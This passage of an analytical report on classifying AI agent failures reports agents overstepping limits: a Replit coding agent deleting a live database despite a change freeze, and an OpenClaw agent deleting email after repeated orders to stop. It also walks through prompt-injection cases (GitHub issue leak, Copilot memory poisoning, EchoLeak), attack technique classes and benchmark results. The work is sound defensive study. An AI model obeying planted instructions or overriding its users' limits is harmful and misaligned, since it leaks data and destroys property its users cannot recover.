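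Only OWASP's excessive agency and CWE's failure to check a model's output clearly group the first and third incidents, in which the same report leaves the company. Both categories describe the software around the model and apply regardless of what made the model go wrong. This grouping would suit an engineer deciding whether the assistant needs a send tool, but a researcher studying why models obey strangers would want the incidents classified differently. A single label can't meet both needs, which is why *AgentDoG* (2026), a framework for monitoring agents, separately records the source of a risk, the way the agent failed and the resulting harm.

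## How a failure taxonomy should record them

A taxonomy can sort incidents by the attack, the underlying flaw or what the agent did. The forwarded sales report is an indirect prompt injection if sorted by attack, a missing permission check if sorted by flaw and an unauthorised disclosure if sorted by action. All three labels are correct, but each groups the report with different incidents, so the choice of label affects which other incidents people learn to prevent when they study its category.

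### The case for sorting by action

Suppose an agent deletes a folder of family photographs. An attacker may have planted an instruction to delete it, the agent may have misread a request to tidy the desktop, or it may have classed the folder as clutter and deleted it unprompted. The loss is the same in all three cases, and a rule that the agent can't delete anything without approval could have prevented it.

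Schemes that classify failures by cause put such incidents in separate categories. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* files an agent that runs an attacker's code under safety, and an agent that deletes active files because they match the word "old" under alignment. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covers prompt injection under agentic safety, and destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals in its alignment assessment. A company that wants to know how likely a model is to destroy its files would have to read both sections.

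OWASP's excessive agency category avoids this split because it applies "regardless of what caused the malfunction" (Agentic AI Secured, *Excessive Agency Explained*).

Records of real harm also favour this approach. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam et al., 2026) examines 199 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Of the 72 that caused real-world harm, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injections. Prompt injections made up 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real products. A taxonomy built from published attacks would therefore leave out most of the incidents that caused real-world harm.

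Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, go further and sort 695 incidents by what went wrong between the person and the system. Their 12 overlapping categories depend on what people could see, stop or undo, and three deletions therefore illustrate three different categories:

- Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database despite an explicit freeze on changes (insufficient control).
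- A Cursor coding agent deleted a database and its backups in about nine seconds (no timely intervention).
- An OpenClaw agent kept deleting a user's email after repeated commands to stop (intervention failure).

A failure taxonomy can put an attack and an accident in the same category. Wang, Zhu and colleagues illustrate limited visibility with one of each. In the attack, someone used deceptive prompts to make a trading agent transfer about $106,200 in cryptocurrency, and nobody saw the queued instructions until the money had gone. In the accident, an agent removed family photographs while its user could not see which files it was deleting. Showing users an agent's pending actions would help with both.

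### What an attacker changes

The main objection is that an attacker looks for the agent's weakest point, whereas an accident happens only when ordinary work leads the agent to a hazard. A company can estimate its accident rate from its own past if its work stays much the same. A year without a successful attack is much weaker evidence about the next year, because someone may discover a better attack or decide to target the company.

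The two prompt injections among 72 harmful incidents are a poor guide to the risk, because few people may have tried such attacks or the victims may not have noticed them. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) also warn in *The Agent Incident Registry* that public incident counts can't give failure rates, since nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble.

Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt 96 of their incidents as offline tests and ran five current models on them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 26% of sessions without an attacker but in none of the 138 sessions that contained untrusted instructions. This comparison may understate the risk from attacks, because the planted texts were fixed and a better attacker can do far more damage, as the tests of Claude Opus 5 showed.

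In the same tests, with checks on tool calls such as lists of allowed actions and spending caps, the five models together caused harm in 26 of 730 sessions, or about 4%. In versions of the scenarios written to get around the checks, they caused harm in 98 of 352 sessions, or 28%. The comparison is rough because only some of the scenarios had such a version.

Attackers can also discard their failures. Damianakis and Psounis report that only about 2% of the distinct submissions to two public prompt-injection contests achieved their objective. An attacker who finds one that works can send it to everyone.

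The remedies differ too. A detector for planted instructions has nothing to find when an agent deletes a database by mistake. In a set of scenarios that mostly had no attacker, a warning after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence reduced harm to one session in 40 for Sonnet 4.6. In one of the attacks, by contrast, a tool's supplier changed its description after the user had approved the tool. Tying the approval to a fingerprint of the description, instead of to the tool's name, reduced harm from 15 of 16 sessions to none of 16.

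A company also has to respond differently to an attack. If it finds a planted email, it should check whether the sender has written to anyone else, which would be pointless after an accident.

These differences are a good reason to record whether a failure involved an attacker. They are a weaker reason to give attacks their own taxonomy, because some precautions limit the damage from both attacks and the agent's own mistakes. For example, Wang, Alam and colleagues recommend keeping the passwords to live systems away from agents and requiring a person to approve destructive commands.

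### Several fields for each incident

An incident log doesn't have to choose one way of sorting. It can have separate fields for the facts that different readers need:

- who supplied the text that led to the action, and whether that person was attacking the system
- which boundary failed, such as the model's handling of authority, its safety training, or a permission check in the harness
- what the agent did, as shown by its tool calls
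- what harm followed, and whether it happened to a real victim or only in a demonstration

For the sales report incident, the company would record the stranger's text, the two boundaries that failed (the model's handling of authority and the harness's permission check), the unauthorised email and the loss of confidential figures. An engineer could then find the incident by searching for unauthorised emails, and a researcher by searching for text from outsiders.

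A field for the source of the text is also clearer than one for intent. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) classifies harm by what the agent's operator intended, so prompt injection counts as unintentional. Microsoft's 2019 scheme, however, classed attacks as intentional. Two companies could therefore record the same email in opposite ways in a field called "intentional".

Kumar and colleagues already run a public registry of this kind, with 487 records. It has separate fields for who acted, what triggered the event, the type of product, how the event became public and whether anyone suffered real harm. The Replit deletion counts as real harm. EchoLeak, an attack in which a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot disclose data, counts as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

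That distinction changes the totals considerably. Only five of the registry's 285 records of research demonstrations and responsible disclosures involved real harm, compared with 179 of the other 202 records, which cover attacks in the wild and failures without an adversary. A single count of "incidents" would depend heavily on how much researchers had published.

The failed boundary will probably be the hardest field to fill in from public reports. In 390 of the 487 records in Kumar and colleagues' registry, the sources don't report whether a safeguard held. The level of tool access is unknown in all 487. A company should be able to fill in much more from its own logs.

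Investigators can sometimes test what they enter in that field. The report of the Replit incident attributed the deletion to a database that the agent's development work shared with the live site. Wang, Alam and colleagues built two copies of a similar project, one that ran its tests on the live database and one that ran them on a temporary database. Current models wiped the live records in about half the sessions with the shared database, and in none of the 15 sessions without it. This is good evidence that sharing the database can cause such a deletion, though it can't establish what happened at Replit.

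### Nine dimensions of an injection

Chang and colleagues' scheme, published in November 2026, covers only indirect prompt injection but describes it in much more detail. It classifies the complete input to a session, which consists of the planted instruction, the task the user authorised and the relevant facts about the system. These facts include which sources it trusts, what tools it has and whether it keeps a memory.

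Each dimension had to capture something the others did not, and changing its value had to affect which defences would work. For example, a defence that limits what untrusted sources can make an agent do may stop a one-off instruction. But it may miss the same instruction once the agent has saved it to memory, because the agent may later treat its own memory as trusted.

Chang and colleagues used the scheme to code six attacks demonstrated on real systems. In one, the attacker posted an instruction in a public GitHub issue, a bug report or request that anyone can read. When a user asked an agent to deal with the issue, the agent copied private data into a public proposal for a code change. In another, a document about Albert Einstein caused Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise it correctly and ask whether the summary had helped. When the user answered, Copilot saved a malicious instruction to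 its memory.

| Dimension | GitHub leak | Copilot memory |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system trust the source? | No | No |
| Is the attack split across several texts? | No | No |
| Can the user see the text? | Yes | Yes |
| Could a person understand it without decoding? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it wait for a condition? | No | Yes |
| Is it meant to change the agent's lasting state? | No | Yes |
| Is it related to the user's task? | Yes | No |
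| Is it meant to change the agent's actions, or only their content? | Actions | Content |
| Is the user's task meant to succeed? | Yes | Yes |

Both attacks are indirect prompt injections, but they differ on four of the nine dimensions. The other cases include an attack split between two web pages and one hidden with invisible characters in a trusted add-on.

The last few labels describe what the attacker intended, not what the agent did, so they stay the same when an attack works on one run and fails on the next. This suits a benchmark, but a company keeping an incident log would have to record the outcome separately.

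Chang and colleagues then applied the scheme to nine benchmarks. Its nine dimensions form 36 pairs, and each dimension has two values, so each pair has four combinations, or 144 in total. Together, the benchmarks left 19 of these (13.2%) untested. Most of the gaps were among the 36 combinations of two less common properties, such as hidden, split, conditional or lasting attacks, of which 15 were untested.

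These gaps can hide weaknesses. None of the 40 attacks in a sample from AgentDojo succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model in the GPT-5.6 family. Chang and colleagues had another model rewrite these attacks so that each one took effect only under a certain condition, was related to the user's task, and changed only the content of an authorised action. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, the design that separates planning from reading, only one did. The rewriting could also change the user's task, so the three properties may not explain the whole increase.

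They also compared labels from four OpenAI models with human labels on 1,049 cases. The two sets agreed completely on whether an attack was split and whether it needed decoding, but fixed rules decided those labels, not the models' judgement. The disagreements concerned meaning:

- A user asked an agent to pay a bill, and the attack requested a different payment that would reveal which music service the user subscribed to. A model called the attack related to the task because both involved payments. The human label was "unrelated".
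- An attack told the agent to cancel an appointment if a sum came to −1, then supplied the sum 0 − 1. A model called it conditional. The human label was "unconditional", because the condition was already true.

Better instructions could settle both disagreements. But the comparison left out whether the system trusts the source, the dimension that matters most on the authority view, so it gives no evidence that a model can label that dimension reliably.

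### Sorting by how the text is written

Damianakis and Psounis call their taxonomy PIAtlas, and it uses much less context. It classifies only how the attacker constructs the text, and leaves out how the text arrives and what it requests. Its six classes cover the things an attacker can change while making the same request:

- the instruction itself, for example by claiming that it replaces earlier instructions
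- the apparent source, for example by imitating a system message
- how easily a person or filter can read it, for example by encoding it
- the reason to comply, for example by claiming that the matter is urgent
- the situation, for example by presenting the task as a simulation
- the form of the response, for example by forbidding a refusal

The classes divide into 34 techniques, and one text can use several. Below these, PIAtlas lists 131 more specific forms.

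This is particularly useful for checking whether a test resembles what attackers do. Damianakis and Psounis compared texts from 13 benchmarks with a sample from a contest in which people attacked an email assistant with working defences. Only 5% of the benchmark texts disguised their wording, compared with 69% of the contest texts, and 35% faked their source, compared with 76%. Several popular benchmarks for agents cover only two to four of the six classes, so a good score on one of them may be weak evidence of robustness to the other classes.

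PIAtlas is less useful as the main heading in an incident log. EchoLeak combined a reworded instruction with a pretext for following it, but those labels don't show that the attack could disclose a company's data. Damianakis and Psounis found that the decisive trick in many real incidents was how the text reached the agent or how the attacker hid it, which PIAtlas deliberately leaves out. A log could record the six PIAtlas classes in an extra field for incidents that involve an attack.

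Coders can apply the classes quite consistently. When a model and one of the authors labelled the same 300 texts, their agreement scored 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The score for classes somewhat overstates the consistency, because nearly every injection belongs to the instruction class by definition.

### Five cases

The GitHub leak, the Copilot memory attack and the Replit deletion are documented cases, and the other two in the table are invented. In one, the manager jailbreaks her own assistant into writing and sending the fake bank email. In the other, she asks for "the gist" of her messages instead of a summary, and the assistant leaves half of them out.

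| Case | Who supplied the text | Which boundary failed | What the agent did | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub leak | An outsider | Authority over the agent, and limits on moving private data | Published private data | Demonstrated only |
| Copilot memory | An outsider | Authority over the agent, and control of its memory | Saved a malicious instruction | Demonstrated only |
| Fake bank email | The user, as attacker | Safety training | Sent a fraudulent email | Attempted fraud |
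| "The gist" | The user | None | Gave an incomplete summary | Possibly a missed message |
| Replit deletion | The user, with no attack | The freeze on changes, and access to live data | Deleted a database | Real loss of data |

The four fields distinguish all five cases, while single-purpose schemes group some of them together or leave some out. The root causes here follow Wang, Alam and colleagues' definitions.

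| Case | Sorted by attack | Sorted by root cause | Nine dimensions | PIAtlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub leak | Indirect injection | Untrusted instruction | Covered | Covered |
| Copilot memory | Indirect injection | Untrusted instruction | Covered | Covered |
| Fake bank email | Jailbreak | Manipulation or malicious operation | Not covered | Depends on the system's instructions |
| "The gist" | No category | Not an incident | Not covered | Not covered |
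| Replit deletion | No category | Disregarded instruction or wrong target | Not covered | Not covered |

Sorting by action would also separate these five, but only because the actions happen to differ. The fake bank email and the forwarded sales report would both count as emails the agent should not have sent, although a stranger caused one and the account holder caused the other.

Coders could still disagree about any case. In the GitHub leak, the user had asked the agent to deal with the issue, so the agent had some reason to follow the issue's text. One coder might blame the model for obeying an outsider. Another might say that following the issue was reasonable and that the only failure was letting private data reach a public page. If coders can log more than one failed boundary per case, they don't have to choose between these explanations.

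A coder who sees only a later conversation from the Copilot attack might record the agent's own memory as the source of the instruction. Coders therefore need a rule to trace a text back to its original author when the logs allow it.

How the fake bank email is classified depends on whether coders regard the manager as the agent's owner or as someone manipulating it. Wang, Alam and colleagues use "manipulation" for cases where someone persuades an agent in conversation, and "malicious operation" for cases where an agent does what its malicious owner wants. Their set of 199 incidents excludes malicious operation, so the email would count only as manipulation. PIAtlas would include the email if the manager's wording overrode the vendor's instructions, but not if it only got around the model's safety training.

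The disagreement over "the gist" would be about whether it belonged in an incident log at all. Wang, Alam and colleagues require an action through a tool that causes harm or achieves an attacker's goal. A poor summary would not meet that requirement. A company that wants to study brittleness would have to log such cases anyway, and would need to allow "none" as an entry for the failed boundary.

The Replit deletion fits two root causes. The coding guide uses a code freeze as its example of a disregarded instruction, but deleting live data during development work also fits "wrong target". The guide says to choose the cause closest to the agent's decision, but people could still disagree about which cause that is. When a model relabelled the 72 incidents involving real harm without seeing the earlier labels, its labels matched the earlier ones on root cause in 55 incidents and on whether there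 had been an attacker in 66.

Even who acted can be uncertain. Kumar and colleagues marked 113 of their 487 records as debatable on whether the agent acted, was itself the target, or produced output that a person then acted on. By their labels, 33% of the records in which an agent acted involved real harm. Marking the doubtful records let them calculate that different decisions about those records would have put the figure anywhere from 27% to 42%.

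## How security teams should treat the risk

A good incident log can show what went wrong with the sales report, but someone still has to stop the next attack emailed by a stranger. Who does that, and how, depends on whether the company sees these attacks as a separate security risk or as part of general model robustness.

A security team that treats planted instructions as a model quality problem can pick the model with the best scores and wait for a better one. If it treats them as a security risk, it can also remove one of the agent's tools or cap its payments, without first working out why the model obeyed. A team working on quality is usually pleased to halve an error rate from 2% to 1%, whereas a security team asks what an attacker could do with the remaining 1%.

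Completely separating work on text attacks from work on general robustness would be a mistake, because a change that helps with one can harm the other. When Microsoft's testers encouraged an email assistant to check its memory, as a vendor might do to get better answers, their planted instruction worked about twice as often. Anthropic's filter for hacking requests sent some coding work to an older model that was easier to hijack. A security team that doesn't hear about such changes will rely on outdated test results. The model team would also miss useful examples. Forged reasoning works in both jailbreaks and planted text, so an attack from a customer's mailbox may help the team train against both.

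### Who owns the risk

In the manager's case, the people who could have prevented the leak work for different organisations. The model's developer can train it to ignore instructions from strangers, and the vendor can make the harness check who asked for an email to be sent. The manager's employer can decide that the assistant doesn't need to send mail.

Even within one company, it can be unclear which team is responsible. In March, OpenAI (2026) began paying outside researchers for reports of safety problems that may not qualify as security vulnerabilities. The programme accepts third-party prompt injections that make an agent leak data or do something harmful, but excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI covers in occasional private campaigns. The safety and security teams both review the reports and may pass them to each other "depending on scope and ownership". OpenAI therefore handles reports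 of the two attacks separately, although its system cards put both under robustness.

The application security team is usually the best owner of this risk, because it controls the agent's permissions and can change them within hours. The model team should give the security team test results and warn it before changing the model or its instructions. Someone with authority over the business also has to accept the remaining risk. David C of the NCSC says risk owners need to know that no product or appliance will remove the risk entirely.

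### Listing the sources and the tools

The owner should first write a threat model that describes what an attacker could reach and what harm could follow. For an agent, the threat model should list every source of text that an outsider can influence and every tool that could do serious damage.

The manager's assistant reads incoming mail, but it may also read sources that are easy to miss, including shared documents, web pages, plug-in descriptions and notes it saved earlier. The agent OpenClaw appeared in January 2026, and its plug-in marketplace contained 336 malicious entries, according to Microsoft. Microsoft advises companies to treat tool descriptions as code, which means keeping to a version they have checked and watching for changes.

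Suppose the vendor now plans to let the assistant pay invoices. The list of tools might look like this:

| Tool | Worst use by a stranger | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Search the mailbox | Finds confidential mail for another tool to send | Nothing to undo |
| Send mail | Sends anything in the mailbox to anyone | No |
| Pay invoices | Pays the attacker, up to the account's limit | Sometimes, if the bank acts quickly |
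| Save to memory | Keeps the attacker's instruction for later sessions | Yes, once someone finds it |

An agent with five text sources and four tools has 20 source-tool combinations to check. Removing one tool eliminates five of them. A filter on incoming mail affects only the four that involve mail, and it will miss some attacks.

The threat model should also state what the attacker can do. Zhu and Yang assume that an attacker has one chance to place text in one outside source and cannot change the user's request or intervene once the agent has started. This assumption is a reasonable starting point for an email assistant, although a stranger can usually send more than one email.

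### Testing with new attacks

The hijacking evaluations that CAISI published in January 2025 are a good guide to testing, even though the agent it tested is obsolete. AgentDojo, the framework CAISI used, simulates four settings: office work, travel, Slack and banking.

CAISI's staff spent several days fixing bugs and extending the framework. They added attacks meant to make the agent run a malicious program on the user's computer, send out the user's files in bulk, or email a personalised phishing message to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent often followed the instructions in all three types of attack.

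The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that CAISI tested resisted known attacks much better than the previous version, so a company that tried only those attacks might have concluded that the upgrade had largely solved the problem. Attacks designed for the new version raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. The testers developed these attacks on office tasks, but the attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need detailed knowledge of the system.

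Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average across CAISI's five malicious tasks, but the tasks differed widely. They ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. Downloading and running a malicious program was especially worrying because it often succeeded and could lead to a conventional cyberattack. Large-scale data theft succeeded much less often, but CAISI warned against neglecting it because a single success could do great damage.

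Even after 25 attempts at each attack, the average attack success rate was 80%, so here too some scenarios were much harder to break than others. A company needs the results for each scenario to find out which of its own scenarios are weak.

Later tests support CAISI's warning about averages. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which people made 1.8 million prompt-injection attacks on 22 agents in 44 scenarios. Even the worst-performing agent, which ran on Llama 3.3 70B, failed in only 6.49% of its chats, according to Gray Swan. The paper also reports attack success rates near 100% against every agent tested on a benchmark that the organisers built from the contest's data. An agent can therefore have a low failure rate across all the attacks people try and still fail almost every time against a well-chosen set.

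Those agents are also out of date, but the gap between ordinary and stronger attacks persisted in 2026. That year, Gray Swan's improved attacker succeeded against Opus 5 far more often than the original attacker did.

Public results cannot replace a test of the company's own system, with its own tools, permissions and instructions. The security team can run a quick set of attacks on each new model version, then attack a full copy of the system with dummy accounts whenever any part of it changes. It should record both how often the model attempts a harmful action and how often the harness lets that action through. If the team records only the second, it may not notice that a new model is easier to fool, because a strict harness can still block the harmful actions.

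### Deciding whether to release

These two rates also help in estimating the cost of attacks. The expected loss over a month is:

*L* = *n* × *q* × *r* × *h*

Here *n* is the number of attacks, *q* is the share of attacks in which the model does what the attacker wants, *r* is the share of those attacks that the surrounding system lets through, and *h* is the loss from each attack that gets through. Training reduces *q*, permission checks reduce *r*, and spending limits reduce *h*.

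Suppose a company has two agents built on the same model. One can only read messages and show the manager a summary, while the other can also pay invoices. Each faces 50 attacks a month, and neither has any protection outside the model. The figures are invented:

| | Read-only summariser | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, per attempt | 1% | 1% |
| Expected successes a month | 0.5 | 0.5 |
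| Loss from each success | $200 | $20,000 |
| Expected loss a month | $100 | $10,000 |

The agents would get the same score on a test of model quality, but on these figures the company could reasonably release the summariser and hold back the payment agent. The developer would have to cut the attack success rate from 1% to 0.01% to bring the payment agent's expected loss down to $100 by training alone. A harness that capped the loss from each successful attack at $200 would achieve the same reduction without changing the model.

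The company could also require a person to approve each payment. But Microsoft's red teams often defeated human approval steps, so the company should not assume that this would reduce *r* to zero.

The example probably understates the difference between the agents, because a payment agent will attract more attackers. It also considers only the average loss. If the attempts are independent, each agent has about a 40% chance of at least one successful attack in a month. If a single success could bankrupt the company, the company should limit what the agent can do, even if the expected loss is low and the model scores well.

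The summariser can also cause harm. An attacker could make it leave out a message about a contract deadline, or give the manager a false account number to which she then sends money. The security team also needs to check that it is read-only, because some software automatically loads links in the text it displays, which can let an attacker extract data.

### Watching for attacks and responding to them

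David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and its tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so repeated failed tool calls may reveal it before it succeeds. These logs will contain copies of confidential mail, so they need as much protection as the mailbox.

A single tool call may look normal even during an attack. Microsoft found that detecting attacks that build up gradually requires analysing behaviour across a whole session, which most of the systems it tested could not do. Zhu and Yang built a monitor called TrajGuard, which compares an agent's steps with harmful sequences from earlier tests and intervenes if they start to look alike. On AgentDojo, it cut every attack method's success rate to near zero, and the rate for Zhu and Yang's own attack method to 0.0%. But TrajGuard had learned from attacks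 that their method produced, so that result is weak evidence that it would stop a new kind of attack.

If the security team suspects that an attacker has hijacked an agent, it should first revoke the agent's access to its tools. It can then trace the text that caused the hijacking, find out who else received it and check whether the agent saved any of it to memory, because an agent that restarts with the text still in memory may follow it again. If the agent had access to passwords or keys, the team should replace them.

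Blocking an attack's wording does little good. *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) argues that another prompt will appear, often on the same day, and that calling the flaw "fixed" gives users a false sense of security. A rule that sales reports can go only to employees would last longer because it doesn't depend on how the next email is worded.

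### When a flaw gets a CVE identifier

Security teams track known flaws through the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which gives each flaw a public number. Scanning software uses these numbers to warn companies about flaws in the products they run. Vendors often assign the numbers for their own products.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The vendor normally gets the first chance to assign a CVE number. If a flaw is already public and the vendor refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a higher body in the programme must decide whether it is a vulnerability.

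Several rules affect prompt injection:

- A vendor may not decide solely on the basis that the product uses AI.
- Vendors should assign a number whether or not a fix is available.
- Getting past an "inherently imperfect" detector or safeguard should not normally count as a vulnerability.
- If a vendor still can't reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort, it should assign a number.

Under the second rule, a vendor can't refuse just because nobody knows how to eliminate prompt injection. Vendors have a better argument under the third rule, since a model's trained resistance is an imperfect safeguard. But the third rule covers only getting past the safeguard. If the agent then sends confidential data to a stranger, the product has still failed to protect that data.

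Another rule applies when a product is vulnerable because it relies on another product, as an email assistant relies on a model. If the underlying product can be used securely, each application that uses it insecurely must get its own number; otherwise, one number must cover all the applications. People who think a harness can contain a fallible model should therefore favour separate numbers for applications. If every application that uses a fallible model shared one number, a security team could learn almost nothing from it about which ones to repair.

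### How severe was EchoLeak?

The public record for EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, is GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), which lists Copilot as a service hosted by Microsoft. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports that Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and that customers did not need to do anything. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no known exploitation but judged that attackers could automate the attack.

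Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, which is "critical". The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5, which is "high". Both used version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which combines a score for impact with one for how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw. The total depends on "scope", which is whether the attack reaches beyond the part of the system that the vulnerable component controls:

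Scope unchanged: score = impact + exploitability

Scope changed: score = 1.08 × (impact + exploitability)

Microsoft judged that the scope had changed, which gives a total of 1.08 × (4.7 + 3.9), or 9.3 when rounded up to one decimal place, while NVD judged that it had not, which gives 3.6 + 3.9, or 7.5. Microsoft's impact score was higher partly because of the changed scope and partly because it thought an attacker could also alter some data. A change of scope alone would have raised NVD's total to 8.6. Much of the disagreement was therefore about which boundary the attack had crossed, which is close to the central question of the authority view.

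Neither total includes an attack success rate. The nearest measure is attack complexity, which can only be low or high. Both assessors rated it low, which means an attacker can expect the attack to work repeatedly.

Microsoft (2023) added AI flaws to its severity scale that August. If a prompt injection can steal another user's data or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, Microsoft rates it as critical when it needs no interaction from the user and as important when the user has to click something. If the attacker can only influence the model's output, Microsoft treats the case as a content issue and assesses it separately. The same levels apply to adversarial examples, such as altered images. A team can therefore decide how urgent a flaw is without settling whether prompt injection is a kind of robustness failure.

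A company searching by category could easily miss EchoLeak. According to GCVE's record, Microsoft filed it under CWE-74, the broad category for injection flaws, instead of the newer category for prompt injection. CIRCL, a Luxembourg centre that tracks security flaws, lists 32 vulnerabilities under the newer category, and EchoLeak isn't among them.

### Why vendors dispute that it is a bug

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model's susceptibility to hostile input is not a vulnerability, because a model that responds to a hostile prompt is working as designed. It argues that the application around the model should control access and detect attacks. NVIDIA adds that all models have this weakness, so assigning a CVE number to one of them would not help anyone fix it. It makes a possible exception for models with a backdoor that someone deliberately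 planted during training.

NVIDIA is right that the application's developer can often fix the problem fastest. But susceptibility also varies between models. Browser attacks succeeded far less often against Opus 5 than against Opus 4.8, so customers have good reason to care which version they are running. A published success rate shows this difference better than a CVE number, which can only mark a version as affected or unaffected. Even if models never receive CVE numbers, the applications built on them still can, as Copilot did.

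Vendors also disagree with researchers about what a user has agreed to trust. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes an attack through the name of a file. The vendor replied that this was not a security issue because Workspace Trust, a feature that asks users whether they trust a project's files, should deal with it. This defence has some force if users understand that a file's name can direct their assistant, but most people who agree to open a project probably don't expect that.

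An injection may also work on one attempt and fail on the next. OpenAI's bounty programme requires a third-party injection to work at least 50% of the time. This saves reviewers from investigating flukes, but it also excludes some serious attacks. If an email has an independent 10% chance of success each time, an attacker who sends it 15 times has a 79% chance of succeeding at least once.

These disputes affect what customers learn. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that the researcher Aonan Guan found ways to steal secret keys through coding agents from all three companies. Anthropic paid Guan $100 and rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, first said it could not reproduce the problem, then paid $500. Google paid an undisclosed amount. Anthropic added a warning to its documentation, but none of the three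 published a security advisory or assigned a CVE number.

Under the CVE rules, a vendor should disclose a vulnerability and assign it a number if people outside the company need to act or assess their risk. EchoLeak received a number even though customers had nothing to install. Users of Guan's three tools could still be running old versions, which their scanners can't flag without a number.

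## How laws and standards treat the risk

The CVE rules bind only the organisations that take part in the programme. Laws and formal standards apply more widely, and many of those that cover AI use both "robustness" and "security". How they distinguish the two terms affects what a company has to test and report after an agent acts on a stranger's instruction. The main laws and standards mostly separate accidents from attacks, but none creates a separate duty for planted instructions.

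### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers robustness and cybersecurity in separate paragraphs of *Article 15*, which applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the systems or their surroundings, particularly those that come from interacting with people or other systems. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance "by exploiting system vulnerabilities".

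Paragraph 5 also lists attacks that technical solutions must address where appropriate. The list includes poisoned training data, confidentiality attacks, "model flaws", and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act also calls adversarial examples or model evasion.

Machine-learning researchers would use "robustness" for much of what both paragraphs cover. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) matches paragraph 4 to non-adversarial robustness, such as coping with a shift in the data, and paragraph 5 to adversarial robustness. The Act thus separates robustness from security by whether there is an attacker, a different distinction from the one in the authority view. Under Article 15, a doctored photograph and a planted email both belong in paragraph 5, while an accidental misreading of the manager's request belongs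 in paragraph 4.

The job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV is the easiest test of whether the Act's wording covers injected instructions, because software that screens applicants is high-risk under the Act. If the software approves an unqualified applicant, it has made a mistake, and the applicant wrote the text to cause it. But "adversarial examples" and "evasion" are terms from research on classifiers. A provider (the Act's word for a company that develops a system and puts it on the market) could argue that the model worked as designed when it followed a clear instruction. NVIDIA makes a similar argument about CVE numbers.

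That argument probably fails. The list only gives examples of what the solutions must include, and the general sentence before it covers the CV more directly. The applicant is allowed to submit a CV but not to alter the system's decision, and the vulnerability is the model's failure to separate data from instructions.

The general sentence fits jailbreaks less well, because a recruiter who talks the company's own system into breaking its rules is a user, not an unauthorised third party. The list could still cover this case, since it describes harmful inputs without specifying who writes them. The general sentence is therefore closer to the authority view, and the list is closer to the robustness view.

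Article 15 sets no pass mark for any of this. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but doesn't name cybersecurity, the category that covers injections. Article 13 partly fills this gap by requiring a provider's instructions for use to state the level of cybersecurity it has tested. A provider might satisfy that wording by reporting only its resistance to a fixed set of old attacks, although CAISI's experiments showed that such a figure can reveal very little.

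Most agents fall outside Article 15, which applies only to high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of the fields in which stand-alone systems are high-risk. An assistant that summarises a sales manager's email would not normally count as high-risk, even if it can send confidential files to anyone.

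The high-risk rules also do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that the amendments entered into force on 27 July. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay was to give companies access to the necessary technical standards first. The people writing those standards may therefore decide how to test systems against injected CVs before any court considers such a case.

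### Duties on the most capable models

A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that presumptively includes any model whose training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required their developers to:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

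Article 55 doesn't mention robustness, and "cybersecurity" has a narrower meaning there than in Article 15. It covers protecting the model, for instance from theft, but not the people whose agents run on it. Planted instructions would come under adversarial testing instead.

That testing has to look for systemic risks, which means large-scale harm to things such as public health, security or society as a whole. One leaked sales report is far too small to count, but a planted text that hijacked assistants at thousands of companies running the same model might. However, the EU's code of practice for these developers does not include hijacked agents among the four risks they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

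Developers of general-purpose models must also give companies that build on them documentation of the models' capabilities and limitations, with an exception for some open-source models. Weak resistance to planted instructions is a limitation that an email vendor needs to know about. The documentation must be detailed to be useful, because a vendor told only that a model is "robust" learns almost nothing about how well it resists instructions planted in emails.

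### American guidance

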